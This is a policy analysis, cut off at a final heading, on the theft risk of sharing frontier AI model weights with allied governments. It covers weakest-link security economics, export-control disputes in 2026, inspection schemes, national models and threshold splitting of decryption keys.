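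The developer's home country can use an export licence to limit how an ally uses its copy. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An ally with its own copy could have ignored the order and kept running the model.

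The developer could still refuse to send new versions. This threat works best when open models are catching up quickly, because within a few months a copy without updates would be no better than a free download. But an ally could keep improving its old copy, as Z.ai did with the base model of GLM-5.2. And if the model had a dangerous ability that no open model could match, the ally could pass on something valuable long after the updates stopped.

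Security levels don't measure the risk that a holder will hand over the weights, because a holder at SL5 can do so as easily as one at SL2. Modifying the model can also make a later theft worse. If a ministry removes the refusals so that its own cyber forces can use the model, anyone who steals that copy gets a version without those safeguards.

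## Can a group of allies raise the security of its weakest member?

Supporters of sharing expect membership to improve a government's security. A ministry that would guard a copy badly on its own might build better defences to be allowed into the group, and the other members could help it do so. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers (states with real economic or technical weight that can't match the United States or China in AI) are stronger together. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues want the United States and its allies to assess AI threats and build defences together. They think members must be "ready" and "able" as well as willing, and they expect governments to face hard choices about who takes part and what participants must do.

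### How a group could help

The simplest method is to give a government the weights only after someone has verified that it meets an agreed security level, such as SL4. The group has the most influence before it delivers the first copy, because afterwards it can only withhold later versions.

Members could also warn each other about attacks. Suppose a thief has a method with a 20% chance of working at each of five holders, and he tries them in turn. Without warnings, he has a 67% chance of getting the weights. If the targets detect half of his failed attempts and warn the others in time to block the method, his chance falls to 33%, which is still higher than the 20% he would have against a single holder.

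Joint attack exercises, in which a friendly team tries to break into each member's systems, could find weaknesses before a thief does. If the same team attacks every member, the group also learns which one is weakest. Inspectors could look for problems that an attack might miss, such as poorly vetted staff or too many people with permission to copy the weights.

Finally, members could share the cost of a secure building. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models a contest in which the attacker gives up if his ratio of cost to potential gain is higher than the defender's ratio of cost to potential loss. Five allies defending one copy together have about five times as much at stake as one of them alone, so far more effort is worthwhile for them. They lose this advantage if each defends its own copy and considers only its own losses.

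Sharing costs can also cause delays. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite ITER, a fusion project funded by several powers and running nine years behind schedule. A similar delay would defeat the purpose of a building meant to protect a model, because open-weight rivals may match that model within months.

### How much better each member must become

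Suppose a developer is the only holder of the weights and has a 10% chance of losing them to theft in a year. If thefts are independent, five holders together are no riskier only if each has at most about a 2.1% chance. The limit is higher if the holders share some weaknesses.

| Holders | Highest yearly chance for each, if thefts are independent | The same, if half of each holder's risk is one shared flaw |
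|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The developer is one of the five, so it has to improve too. If its own risk stays at 10%, the group can't break even however good the allies' security is. If its risk falls to 5%, the four governments must each get theirs down to about 1.3%.

Going from 10% to 2.1% means stopping about four in every five thefts that would now succeed. Suppose insiders account for four points of the 10%, suppliers for three and network break-ins for three. Ending insider theft would still leave 6%, and ending any two of the three would leave at least 3%. So a holder would have to improve against nearly every kind of attack, or add a barrier, such as a strict limit on outgoing data, that stops most of whatever gets past the others.

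In RAND's scheme, that probably means moving up at least one level, such as from SL3 to SL4. But RAND did not give a yearly chance of theft for each level, so it is unclear whether moving up one level would cut that chance fivefold.

The calculation also makes sharing look better than it is, because it compares five holders that have improved their security with one that hasn't. If the allies gave the developer the same help without receiving copies, the developer's risk alone would be 2.1%, and five holders would again be nearly five times as risky. Sharing copies makes up for the added risk only if it causes the improvement, for example because a parliament will pay for security only if its own country gets the model.

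### Why members do too little

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied how much people contribute to something they all benefit from, such as a shared defence. Varian applied the idea to computer systems, using city walls as an example. The defence can depend on everyone's total work, on the lowest point of the wall, or only on the best of several walls. If a thief can make only one attempt and picks the holder that is easiest to steal from, the security of copied weights depends on the weakest holder, like a wall that is only as good as its lowest point.

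In Varian's model, each member chooses an effort x, which costs c per unit, and places a value v on the system's security. The probability P that the system holds depends on the smallest effort any member makes. A member raises its effort until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost, where vP′(x) = c. It stops earlier if it reaches the lowest effort among the other members, because further effort would not make the system more secure.

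Many outcomes are therefore stable, including one in which nobody makes any effort, since no member gains by starting alone. The best outcome that members will reach voluntarily depends on the member whose benefit is lowest relative to its cost. Among allies, that might be a small state for which a secure building is a heavy expense, or one with little AI industry that doesn't think a theft would hurt it much.

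Larger groups are more likely to include such a member, so security tends to fall as they grow. Varian finds that voluntary effort is at the best level for the group when all members are identical, whatever the group's size, so the problem comes from differences between members. Suppose five allies value security equally, and each unit of effort costs four of them 1 and the fifth 3. Left alone, they all stop when each ally's benefit from another unit falls to 3. The group would do best to continue until that benefit fell to 1.4, the average cost, which would require the other four to help pay the fifth's costs.

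A thief who can try every holder creates a different problem. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) opens with the example of airline baggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a suitcase checked in at Malta, and nobody inspected it when it changed planes at Frankfurt and London. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from a careless airline.

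In their example, screening costs 185 and removes an expected loss of 200 from an airline's own bags. If the other airline also screens, spending 185 to save 200 is worthwhile. If the other doesn't, there is a 10% chance that one of the other airline's bags will destroy the plane anyway, so screening saves only 180 and isn't worth the cost. The situation is therefore stable if both airlines screen or if neither does, although both would be better off if both screened.

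Unlike a bomb, which can destroy only one plane, a break-in can spread through a whole computer network. Kunreuther and Heal show that on such a network, the incentive to protect one machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. They also assume that several failures do no more damage than one, which fits the theft of model weights well.

Suppose each of five allies would lose 1,000 if anyone's copy were stolen, and each can pay to remove its own 10% risk.

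- If the other four are perfectly secure, removing the risk is worth 100 to the member that pays.
- If the other four each have a 10% risk as well, it is worth 66, because about a third of the time someone would steal the weights from one of them anyway.
- If three of the others are perfectly secure and the fourth has a 60% risk, it is worth only 40.

One very weak member therefore discourages the rest more than four mediocre ones do. In a group this small, however, a bigger reason for underinvestment is that a government may ignore its allies' losses. If four of the five allies are secure, removing the remaining risk is worth 100 to each of the five, or 500 in total, but the fifth would refuse to spend 150 on it if it counted only its own loss.

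Real governments don't fit these models exactly because they also care about their reputations. Leaking an ally's AI model would damage a government's reputation, which gives it a reason to spend more on security than the figures suggest, provided it expects others to find out.

### What the economists recommend

Kunreuther and Heal list several remedies, some of which suit governments better than others. A fine or a subsidy can make up the difference between what protection costs a member and what the member gains from it. In the example where all five allies have a 10% risk, protection is worth 66 to each. If it costs 90, a fine of just over 24 for going without it, or a subsidy of the same size, would be enough to persuade them. A group of states can't easily fine a member, but it can withhold the next version of the model, which would work much like a fine. Subsidies would suit a poor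 member that wants to meet the standard.

They also consider making whoever causes a loss pay for it, but warn that finding out who that was can be slow and expensive. It would be harder still with weights, since every holder has the same file. Developers could make small changes to each copy so that a published one could be traced to its holder. But a thief might train the model further to hide the changes, and if a state stole the model and kept it secret, nobody else would have a copy to check.

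Varian found that liability regardless of fault doesn't generally produce the right level of effort when security depends on the weakest member. He recommends setting a standard of care, so that a member would have to pay for the others' losses after a theft only if it had fallen short of the standard. The standard would also give everyone a level to aim for, which matters when doing nothing is one of the stable outcomes. No obvious court could enforce this between governments, and compensation wouldn't recover the stolen weights, but allies could use the same standard to decide who keeps receiving new models.

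Kunreuther and Heal also suggest an association that refuses to deal with members that break its rules. Airlines, for example, could refuse bags from any airline that doesn't screen them. This threat works because an airline needs the others to keep accepting its bags, but a government that already has the weights can keep using them even if its allies stop dealing with it. Allies would therefore need to enforce most of the rules before delivering the first copy.

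The order in which members act also matters. In Varian's model, members that act in turn and can see what the others have done reach the best voluntary outcome and avoid the one in which nobody tries. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, found that the smallest group whose investment would persuade everyone else to invest is also the cheapest one to start with. This favours starting with a few well-protected allies and letting others join once they meet the same standard.

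### Australia and Britain change their rules

Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS security partnership in 2021 to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and share other military technology, but many American transfers needed an individual export licence. In December 2023 Congress agreed to exempt Australia and Britain from many of these licences, provided that the US State Department first found their export controls comparable to America's.

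Australia's parliament passed the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act in March 2024. The act removed the need for permits on most transfers to Britain and the United States. It also created a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, of passing controlled technology to certain foreigners without a permit, even inside Australia. Britain's National Security Act 2023 had already created offences for passing protected information to foreign powers, and Britain introduced a general licence for trade with its two partners. The State Department put off its decision on certifying the two countries in April 2024 but certified both in August, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

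This is good evidence that allies will quickly change their laws to get access to something valuable. Australia did so even though its universities feared the new offences would hamper work with foreign researchers. It is weaker evidence that allies will improve their security, because the State Department was judging export laws, which punish illegal transfers but don't make engineering firms update their software. American officials also vet the companies that want to use the exemption, which helps, but nobody has published figures showing that fewer secrets leak as a result.

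### The American rule on weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put export controls on model weights for the first time. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open one. Companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries could move weights abroad without applying for a licence each time, but they had to meet security conditions if they stored the weights outside that group. The rule set similar conditions for data centres in other countries that wanted large numbers of advanced chips.

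The department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, two days before companies had to start complying with most of its requirements. So there is no record of whether the security conditions worked or how officials would have checked server rooms in other countries.

The rule does show how much trouble a government can cause by sorting its allies. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners, and the European Commission objected the day the rule came out. When the Commerce Department dropped the rule, it said the policy would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Poland, a NATO ally, was not a partner and could not have become one by building better data centres, because the department had chosen the partners by country. A standard open to any ally should cause less resentment, though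 some allies would still fail it.

Governments sometimes exclude an ally on security grounds. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 because it had bought a Russian air defence system, which American officials feared would help Russia learn to detect the aircraft. Turkish firms made more than 900 of the F-35's parts, and the Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million replacing those suppliers. An ally that supplied money, staff or electricity to a joint AI project would be similarly hard to remove.

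### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed a declaration on protecting the technology behind AI. All ten take part in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains that the text calls AI "super intelligence" because President Trump renamed it by executive order.

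The declaration defines sensitive technologies as including software and knowledge whose theft would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. That could easily cover model weights, but the full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), never mentions them. The declaration calls protecting these technologies "a shared endeavor" and says each participant is safer when all are vigilant. It also proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

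It contains no security standard, inspections or penalties, so for now no signatory has to change how it protects models. Some of this may come later. The signatories' officials discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, and the Emirati delegate also discussed end-to-end protection of AI models with the president of the security company CrowdStrike, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

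The group may also be about to grow. A News reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later. The declaration requires little of its nine members, far less than AUKUS required of two allies. That makes it easy to gather many members, which suits an agreement on supply chains, but it would be a poor way to choose who holds weights.

### Inspecting an ally

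Countries often dislike letting even a close ally look inside their networks. After the NSA found Chinese hackers in Japan's defence systems in 2020, its director flew to Tokyo to warn the government. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that the Americans later offered to send a team to help look for the intruders, but Japanese officials were uncomfortable having another country's military on their networks. The two sides agreed that Japanese companies would check the systems and American experts would review the results. By late 2021, the newspaper said, American officials thought Japan had made too little progress.

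Japan did improve its security, with larger cyber defence budgets and a 2024 law that extended its security clearances to economic secrets. An ally found the intrusion and pushed for better defences, but it could not force Japan to let it into the networks, and the work took years. If Japan had held a copy of the weights on those networks, other allies would have been at risk throughout that time.

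NATO's Office of Security inspects how member states handle the alliance's secrets, so governments will accept inspections as a condition of joining. Those inspections cover shared information, which the alliance has some claim to check. A government may be less willing to show foreigners a network that also holds its own secrets. Keeping the weights on a separate network, which it should do anyway, could reduce this problem.

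Even a strict inspection may not reach the companies that do the work. The F-35 data stolen in Adelaide came from a firm four contracts below the main suppliers. The United States required its defence contractors to meet a common set of security controls by the end of 2017 but mostly relied on them to report their own compliance. The Pentagon began to phase certification into its contracts only in November 2025, including for subcontractors that handle the same kind of data. The richest member took about eight years to start checking its own suppliers, so a treaty that relies on each government to do this will probably leave gaps.

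### Checking security without seeing everything

An inspector who knows how a site protects its weights also knows where to attack it, so each government has a reason to hide the details. Bucknall and colleagues studied a similar problem between rivals, who want evidence that the other side is keeping its word but don't want to reveal their own secrets. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be among the safest subjects for rivals to work on together.

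Allies could agree in advance what an inspector may measure, and share the designs of their defences without showing how each site uses them. There are precedents for both. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries could fly over each other's territory, but only with agreed sensors of limited resolution, and the country below could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of its nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union, because the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

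Britain and Norway took the idea further in a project that began in 2007. Their scientists built a device to check whether a sealed container held weapons-grade plutonium. The inspector saw only a green or red light, and the measurements stayed inside the device. A comparable check for weights might confirm that every program running in the enclave was on an approved list, without naming the programs. Chips with a sealed, encrypted area can already report some of this, but their reports are only as reliable as the chips.

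Under the European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework, hired testers attack a bank's live systems. Regulators in other countries can accept a certificate that a proper test took place, without seeing what the testers found. The certificate doesn't show that the bank resisted the attack, so allies sharing model weights would want to know at least whether the testers reached the weights file.

Even test attacks would leave a lot of doubt about how secure a holder is. Suppose the testers are as good as the real attackers, and each attempt is independent. A holder with a 10% chance of losing the weights to one attempt would resist a single test 90% of the time, and it would have to face 29 tests before its chance of resisting them all fell below 5%. A holder with a 60% chance of losing them would resist four tests in a row less than 3% of the time. A few tests could therefore expose a ministry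 with very poor security, which is the member that matters most in a small group. They could not confirm that a fairly good holder had reduced its risk from 10% to 2.1%. To confirm that, allies would have to rely on detailed inspections of buildings, software and staff, the kind of check governments are most reluctant to allow.

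## Does refusing allies a copy lower the risk or lead them to build their own models?

Allies could deny the weights to a government that fails an inspection or won't allow one. How much this reduces the risk of theft depends on what that government does instead. It might keep using the model remotely, download an open-weight one, or train its own, which thieves could then try to steal. In 2026 the United States twice restricted its allies' access to American models, and some allies responded by promising to develop more AI themselves.

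### Nineteen days without Mythos

In early June, about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, including France, Japan and Australia, could use Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws in their computer systems, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. They worked in sectors such as energy, water and health. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards.

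Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of both models, and Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered even its own foreign employees. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The United States had never before used export controls to cut off foreign users of a frontier model.

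The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), it was Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, but the government's letter didn't give outsiders enough detail to judge.

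The order came just before the G7 summit in Evian, France. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the meeting that sharing the best models was in the "mutual interest" of Europe and America, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use American models for cyber defence, but the summit ended without an agreement on it. French President Emmanuel Macron said nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

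On 26 June the Commerce Department let a limited group of American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return for the lifting of controls, it had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on how to release future ones, and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

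### Disputes in Ankara and London

Lifting the controls didn't settle who would decide the next time. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, described European frustration shortly before NATO met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. European Union institutions had openly demanded access to Mythos, and at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it. Stanciuc expected the dispute to be discussed informally and hardly mentioned on the official agenda.

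A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI, Britain's AI testing body, was one of only a handful of organisations that had both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). But when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it gave the model only to American organisations. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

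Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior official quoted by Mint said the White House wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. AISI had tested earlier models before release, but the official's claim about past policy could still be true if American testers always went first.

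On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about it, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is weak evidence that the request was dropped, because it reportedly concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and he didn't list the other models. The current American rules are also unclear. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote on 13 October that the administration still hadn't published its framework for new models, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

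### Nobody publicly asked for weights

In all of these disputes, governments wanted access to a model, the G7 countries to use it for cyber defence and Britain to test it before release. None publicly asked for the weights, though one of them may have done so privately.

Two British academics, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, came closest to making such a request. They recommend running frontier AI locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch", according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). With a closed American model, that would mean having the weights on machines in Britain. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and the British government has not adopted the idea. But governments have had good reason to consider it since June, when remote users lost access to Mythos within hours.

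The disputes are therefore better evidence of what happens when the United States refuses allies access than when it refuses them a copy. A government that can rely on remote access has less reason to train its own model. Someone who worries mainly about theft could consistently want Washington to keep the weights in the United States and promise never to cut off allies' remote access.

### Why refusal might backfire

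The case against refusing allies a copy is that a government that can lose a vital tool overnight will pay for one it controls. Each government that does so creates another set of weights to steal, probably held by people with less experience of protecting them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that the June order and the White House's early look at new models encourage a push for "AI sovereignty". It cites the European Commission's plans for European AI tools and computing infrastructure, and a group of British companies, including BAE Systems and Babcock, that plans to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

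Some leaders have said much the same. At the G7, Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Britain evidently still lacked full trust in the US after regaining access. In October, while announcing that AISI had its access, Narayan said Britain must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relies on someone else's technology. He also planned to argue for developing more technology at home, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

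But much of this began before the cut-off. AP describes the Commission's plans as part of an already growing distrust of American technology companies. The British minister announced the £1.6 billion to the Lords four days after the order, so it must have been in preparation before then. Macron's pledge is a clearer response to the order, but making a pledge at a summit is much easier than building a frontier model.

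Woodward and Rogoyski offer satellite navigation as a precedent. The possibility that the United States might deny others its GPS signal led Europe to fund its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived one and China built one. Only the Europeans were American allies, and they built one system together. So the precedent supports the claim that allies will duplicate what they fear losing, but it doesn't suggest that each will do so alone.

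The atomic bomb is a closer parallel because its design was a secret that thieves wanted. After the United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets in 1946, Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. It had already set up a research centre and planned a plutonium reactor before the cutoff, so it might well have gone ahead anyway. France also built a bomb, but the other NATO members relied on American protection instead, and some hosted American bombs. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has since reinforced that choice, but AI has no equivalent treaty.

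### Why most allies might go without

The counterargument is that most governments refused a copy couldn't build anything comparable. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, though middle powers can keep some freedom of choice by working together. Woodward and Rogoyski call head-to-head competition "all but impossible" because the United States and China have invested so much money, infrastructure and talent.

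Of Britain's £1.6 billion, £1.1 billion is for a hardware plan and £500 million is for investment in British AI firms. The £500 million would have paid for about three training runs at the cost that RAND cited for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2024. But the money is for several firms, newer models presumably cost much more to train, and a developer also has to pay for experiments and staff. The developer would then have to spend that much again within months to stay ahead of models that anyone can download.

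A new project would also depend on American-designed chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department added five countries to about 40 that need licences for advanced chips, and required licences worldwide for data centres that sell a lot of computing power to Chinese companies (Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026)). These rules are mostly about China, so a project in Western Europe could presumably still buy its chips. But a government that builds its own model because it fears an American cut-off should fear losing access to chips too.

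Many governments would probably turn to open-weight models instead. RUSI expects restrictions to encourage this and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Running a downloaded model adds nothing to the risk of theft, because a thief can download it too. If refused allies do this, refusal leaves fewer secret copies than sharing would. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that open models are only a partial substitute. They add that Washington has reportedly considered restricting Chinese models at home, and if it asked its allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply and their fallback.

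The appeal of building a national model also depends on how far closed models are ahead of free ones. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls this gap the "frontier premium" and combines it with the speed of progress to describe four possible futures. When the gap is small, allies have little reason to build their own model, and there is little to gain from stealing a closed one. When the gap is large and progress is fast, the United States has the most reason to restrict its models, and its allies have the most reason to want their own but would find it hardest to catch up. The article suggests that some middle powers may then do best to control something the American AI industry needs, which would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

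So refusal gives allies the strongest motive to build a frontier model when they are least able to. The argument that refusal backfires is most convincing when the best closed models are clearly better than free ones but a rich ally, or a group of allies, could still catch up. The Carnegie article also says that many governments have yet to make any serious moves.

### Pooled, copied and separate models

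Suppose five allied governments want a frontier model. The table compares three ways they could get one, using invented yearly chances of theft and assuming that each theft is independent of the others. It leaves out the American developers' own copies, which exist in all three cases.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year | What the thief gets |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled model at one site, 2% | 2% | The allies' joint model |
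| One American model copied to five governments, 2% each | 9.6% | A leading American model |
| Five separate national models, 5% each | 22.6% | One of five models, probably weaker |

The 5% is higher because each government would be protecting a whole training project for the first time, and its researchers would need to work on the weights. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, has said that even the leading AI companies couldn't stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). A smaller national project would struggle to do better. But thieves may make less effort to steal a weaker model, in which case 5% is too high.

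On these figures, a theft is more than twice as likely with five national models as with five copies, and more than eleven times as likely as with one pooled model. Expected harm is roughly the chance of a theft multiplied by the harm it would do, so the five national models would still be less harmful than the five copies if stealing a national model did less than about 42% as much harm as stealing the American one.

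It could easily be less than that. Epoch AI and AISI estimate that open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. A national model further behind than that would be worth almost nothing to a thief, however poorly guarded, unless it had some special ability or secret training data. Stanciuc reports that European allies are building their own defence AI, and a rival might want to steal a military model even if it were mediocre at everything else.

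The table is also based on the assumption that all five governments would build a model if refused a copy, which is the assumption most favourable to sharing. If each instead has some chance, q, of building one, a refused ally adds a theft risk of q times 5%, compared with 2% with a copy. The two are equal when q is 40%. If a stolen national model did half as much harm as a stolen American one, q would have to be above 80% for refusal to be the worse choice. RUSI names only one national project that openly aims at the frontier, the British one, and it has not yet produced a model. Going by that, 40% looks too high for allies in general, though it might be about right for the richest few.

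Giving a government a copy might not stop it from building its own model. Britain kept making its own warheads after the 1958 agreement gave it access to American designs. A copy of a model is weaker insurance than a warhead design, because the developer can withhold new versions and the old one soon falls behind. If the five allies took copies and two of them also built national models, the chance of at least one theft would be 18.4%, compared with 9.6% for copies alone. An agreement could require governments with copies to give up their own projects, but a government that fears being cut off would be reluctant to sign.

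The pooled model has the lowest risk in the table, but refusing allies copies would not automatically lead them to build it. They would have to agree on a site, a budget and who controls the result. If some of them also built their own models out of the same distrust, much of the benefit would disappear.

### Evidence that would settle it

The announcements of June 2026 are poor evidence because too many of the plans were older than the order. Several other things would be more informative:

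- **Budgets passed after June.** If refusal causes new projects, countries that lost access should raise their spending on frontier training by more than they had already planned, and by more than similar countries that had never had Mythos.
- **Chips and electricity.** A frontier project needs a very large data centre, which outsiders can usually see long before there is a model. A government that announces a sovereign model without ordering the chips is probably going to adapt an open one.
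- **How good the models are.** A national model adds to the danger from theft mainly if it can do something that the best free model can't.
- **What happens when access is secure.** If Washington guaranteed access by treaty and France still paid for its own frontier model, the cut-off was not the main reason for the French project.

The last of these could come soonest, because the G7 has already discussed a trusted partners scheme. It would show whether dependable remote access is enough to stop allies from building their own models. Testing whether a copy would stop them is harder, because a developer would first have to give an ally the weights, and governments in the 2026 disputes were still arguing over who could have remote access.

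## Can governments share control of a model without each holding a copy?

A government that agrees not to hold the weights still needs to use the model, and it will want assurance that nobody can cut off its access. Some ways of providing that assurance are already in use, while others need chips that nobody makes yet. The methods also differ in who can switch the model off.

### One site with guaranteed access

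The simplest arrangement keeps the weights at one site and lets every allied government use the model remotely. The allies can then concentrate their money, guards and inspectors there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which discusses a joint project led by the United States, describes a single site as safer against theft than sending the weights to each country, though running the model in several places could make it quicker to use.

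The technology is ready, because customers already use closed models this way. The guarantee is harder. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, advise governments to seek the kind of assurances that states want for energy and defence supplies:

- published criteria for restricting access
- consultation before any restriction
- exceptions for allies
- remedies if the host breaks its word
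- the right to buy a fallback.

Foreign users had none of these when the United States cut them off from Anthropic's models in June 2026. Those who bought access through the big cloud platforms lost it at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic.

A written guarantee would make it more embarrassing for the host to cut off access, but the host could still do so. Woodward and Rogoyski think such assurances are "never fully credible", and that AI is a harder case than satellite navigation because private firms own the models and have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. Those firms have an incentive to resist a cut-off because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, but the June order overrode that incentive. Allies might get a more dependable promise by tying it to something the host needs, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced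 chips.

Some Americans see the power to cut off other people's access as an advantage. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* recommends "controlled, revocable access" to the most advanced systems. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described the administration as already using models, chips and data centres as instruments of American influence.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to prepare for losing access. They recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keeping an open-weight model on local machines with enough chips to run it. The chips are the expensive part. The Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more AI chips for Kimi K3, its open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national facilities for running such models would cost tens of millions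 to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

The fallback would also be noticeably less capable for defenders who had to switch to it. In a July 2026 test on AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Open models have improved since.

### A key split five ways

Threshold custody lets governments share control of weights in storage. Someone encrypts the file, splits the decryption key into shares and gives one to each government. A set number of governments, say any three out of five, can combine their shares to recover the key.

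The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known way to do this in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points aren't enough to fix a parabola, but three are. Suppose the key is 42. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random parabola that equals 42 when x is 0, such as:

f(x) = 42 + 5x + 3x²

Each government receives the value at one point. For x = 1 to 5, the values are 50, 64, 84, 110 and 142. The first three governments can recover the key by calculating 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42, and any other three can do it with different multipliers. Two governments can't, because for any key they guess, some parabola fits both that key and their two points. Real schemes use much longer keys and a form of arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so two shares don't make any key more likely than another.

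Suppose each of five governments has an independent 10% chance of losing its share to a thief in a year. The chance that at least three lose theirs is 0.86%, most of which is the 0.81% chance that exactly three do (10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²). If each government held a full copy of the weights instead, at the same 10% risk, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%.

The group can require a different number of shares. *Comparison of encrypted control approaches and tutorial on dynamic systems* (2022), a paper on controlling machines with encrypted data, describes a scheme in which any two shares are enough. Requiring more shares makes theft harder but also lets fewer governments block the rest. The table also assumes a separate 10% chance that each government will be unwilling or unable to provide its share.

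| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that thieves can recover the key | Chance that the governments can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Splitting the key also makes a very weak member much less dangerous. Suppose four governments each have a 1% chance of losing their share to thieves, and the fifth has a 60% chance. If rebuilding the key takes three of the five shares, the thieves recover it with a probability of about 0.04%. If each government held a full copy of the weights instead, the thieves would get them 62% of the time.

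Shared flaws, however, are more dangerous when governments hold key shares. Suppose half of each government's 10% risk comes from one flaw that would expose all five shares at once. The chance of the key being stolen rises from 0.86% to 5.1%. If the governments held full copies instead, the same overlap in risk would lower the chance of theft from 41% to about 27%. So governments that hold key shares, unlike those that hold copies, should buy their equipment from different makers and store their shares in different ways.

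Stolen shares also accumulate. If the governments keep the same shares for ten years, each has a 65% chance of having its share stolen, and the thieves have a 77% chance of collecting three. Replacing the shares every year and destroying the old ones reduces the thieves' chance to about 8%, because an old share doesn't work with a new one.

Secret sharing is a mature technique. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, has used a similar rule since 2010. At least three of seven appointed volunteers must take part before anyone can use the master key that protects the internet's naming system. But that key can stay inside its protective device while in use, whereas model weights have to be spread across many chips.

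### Running a model that nobody can read

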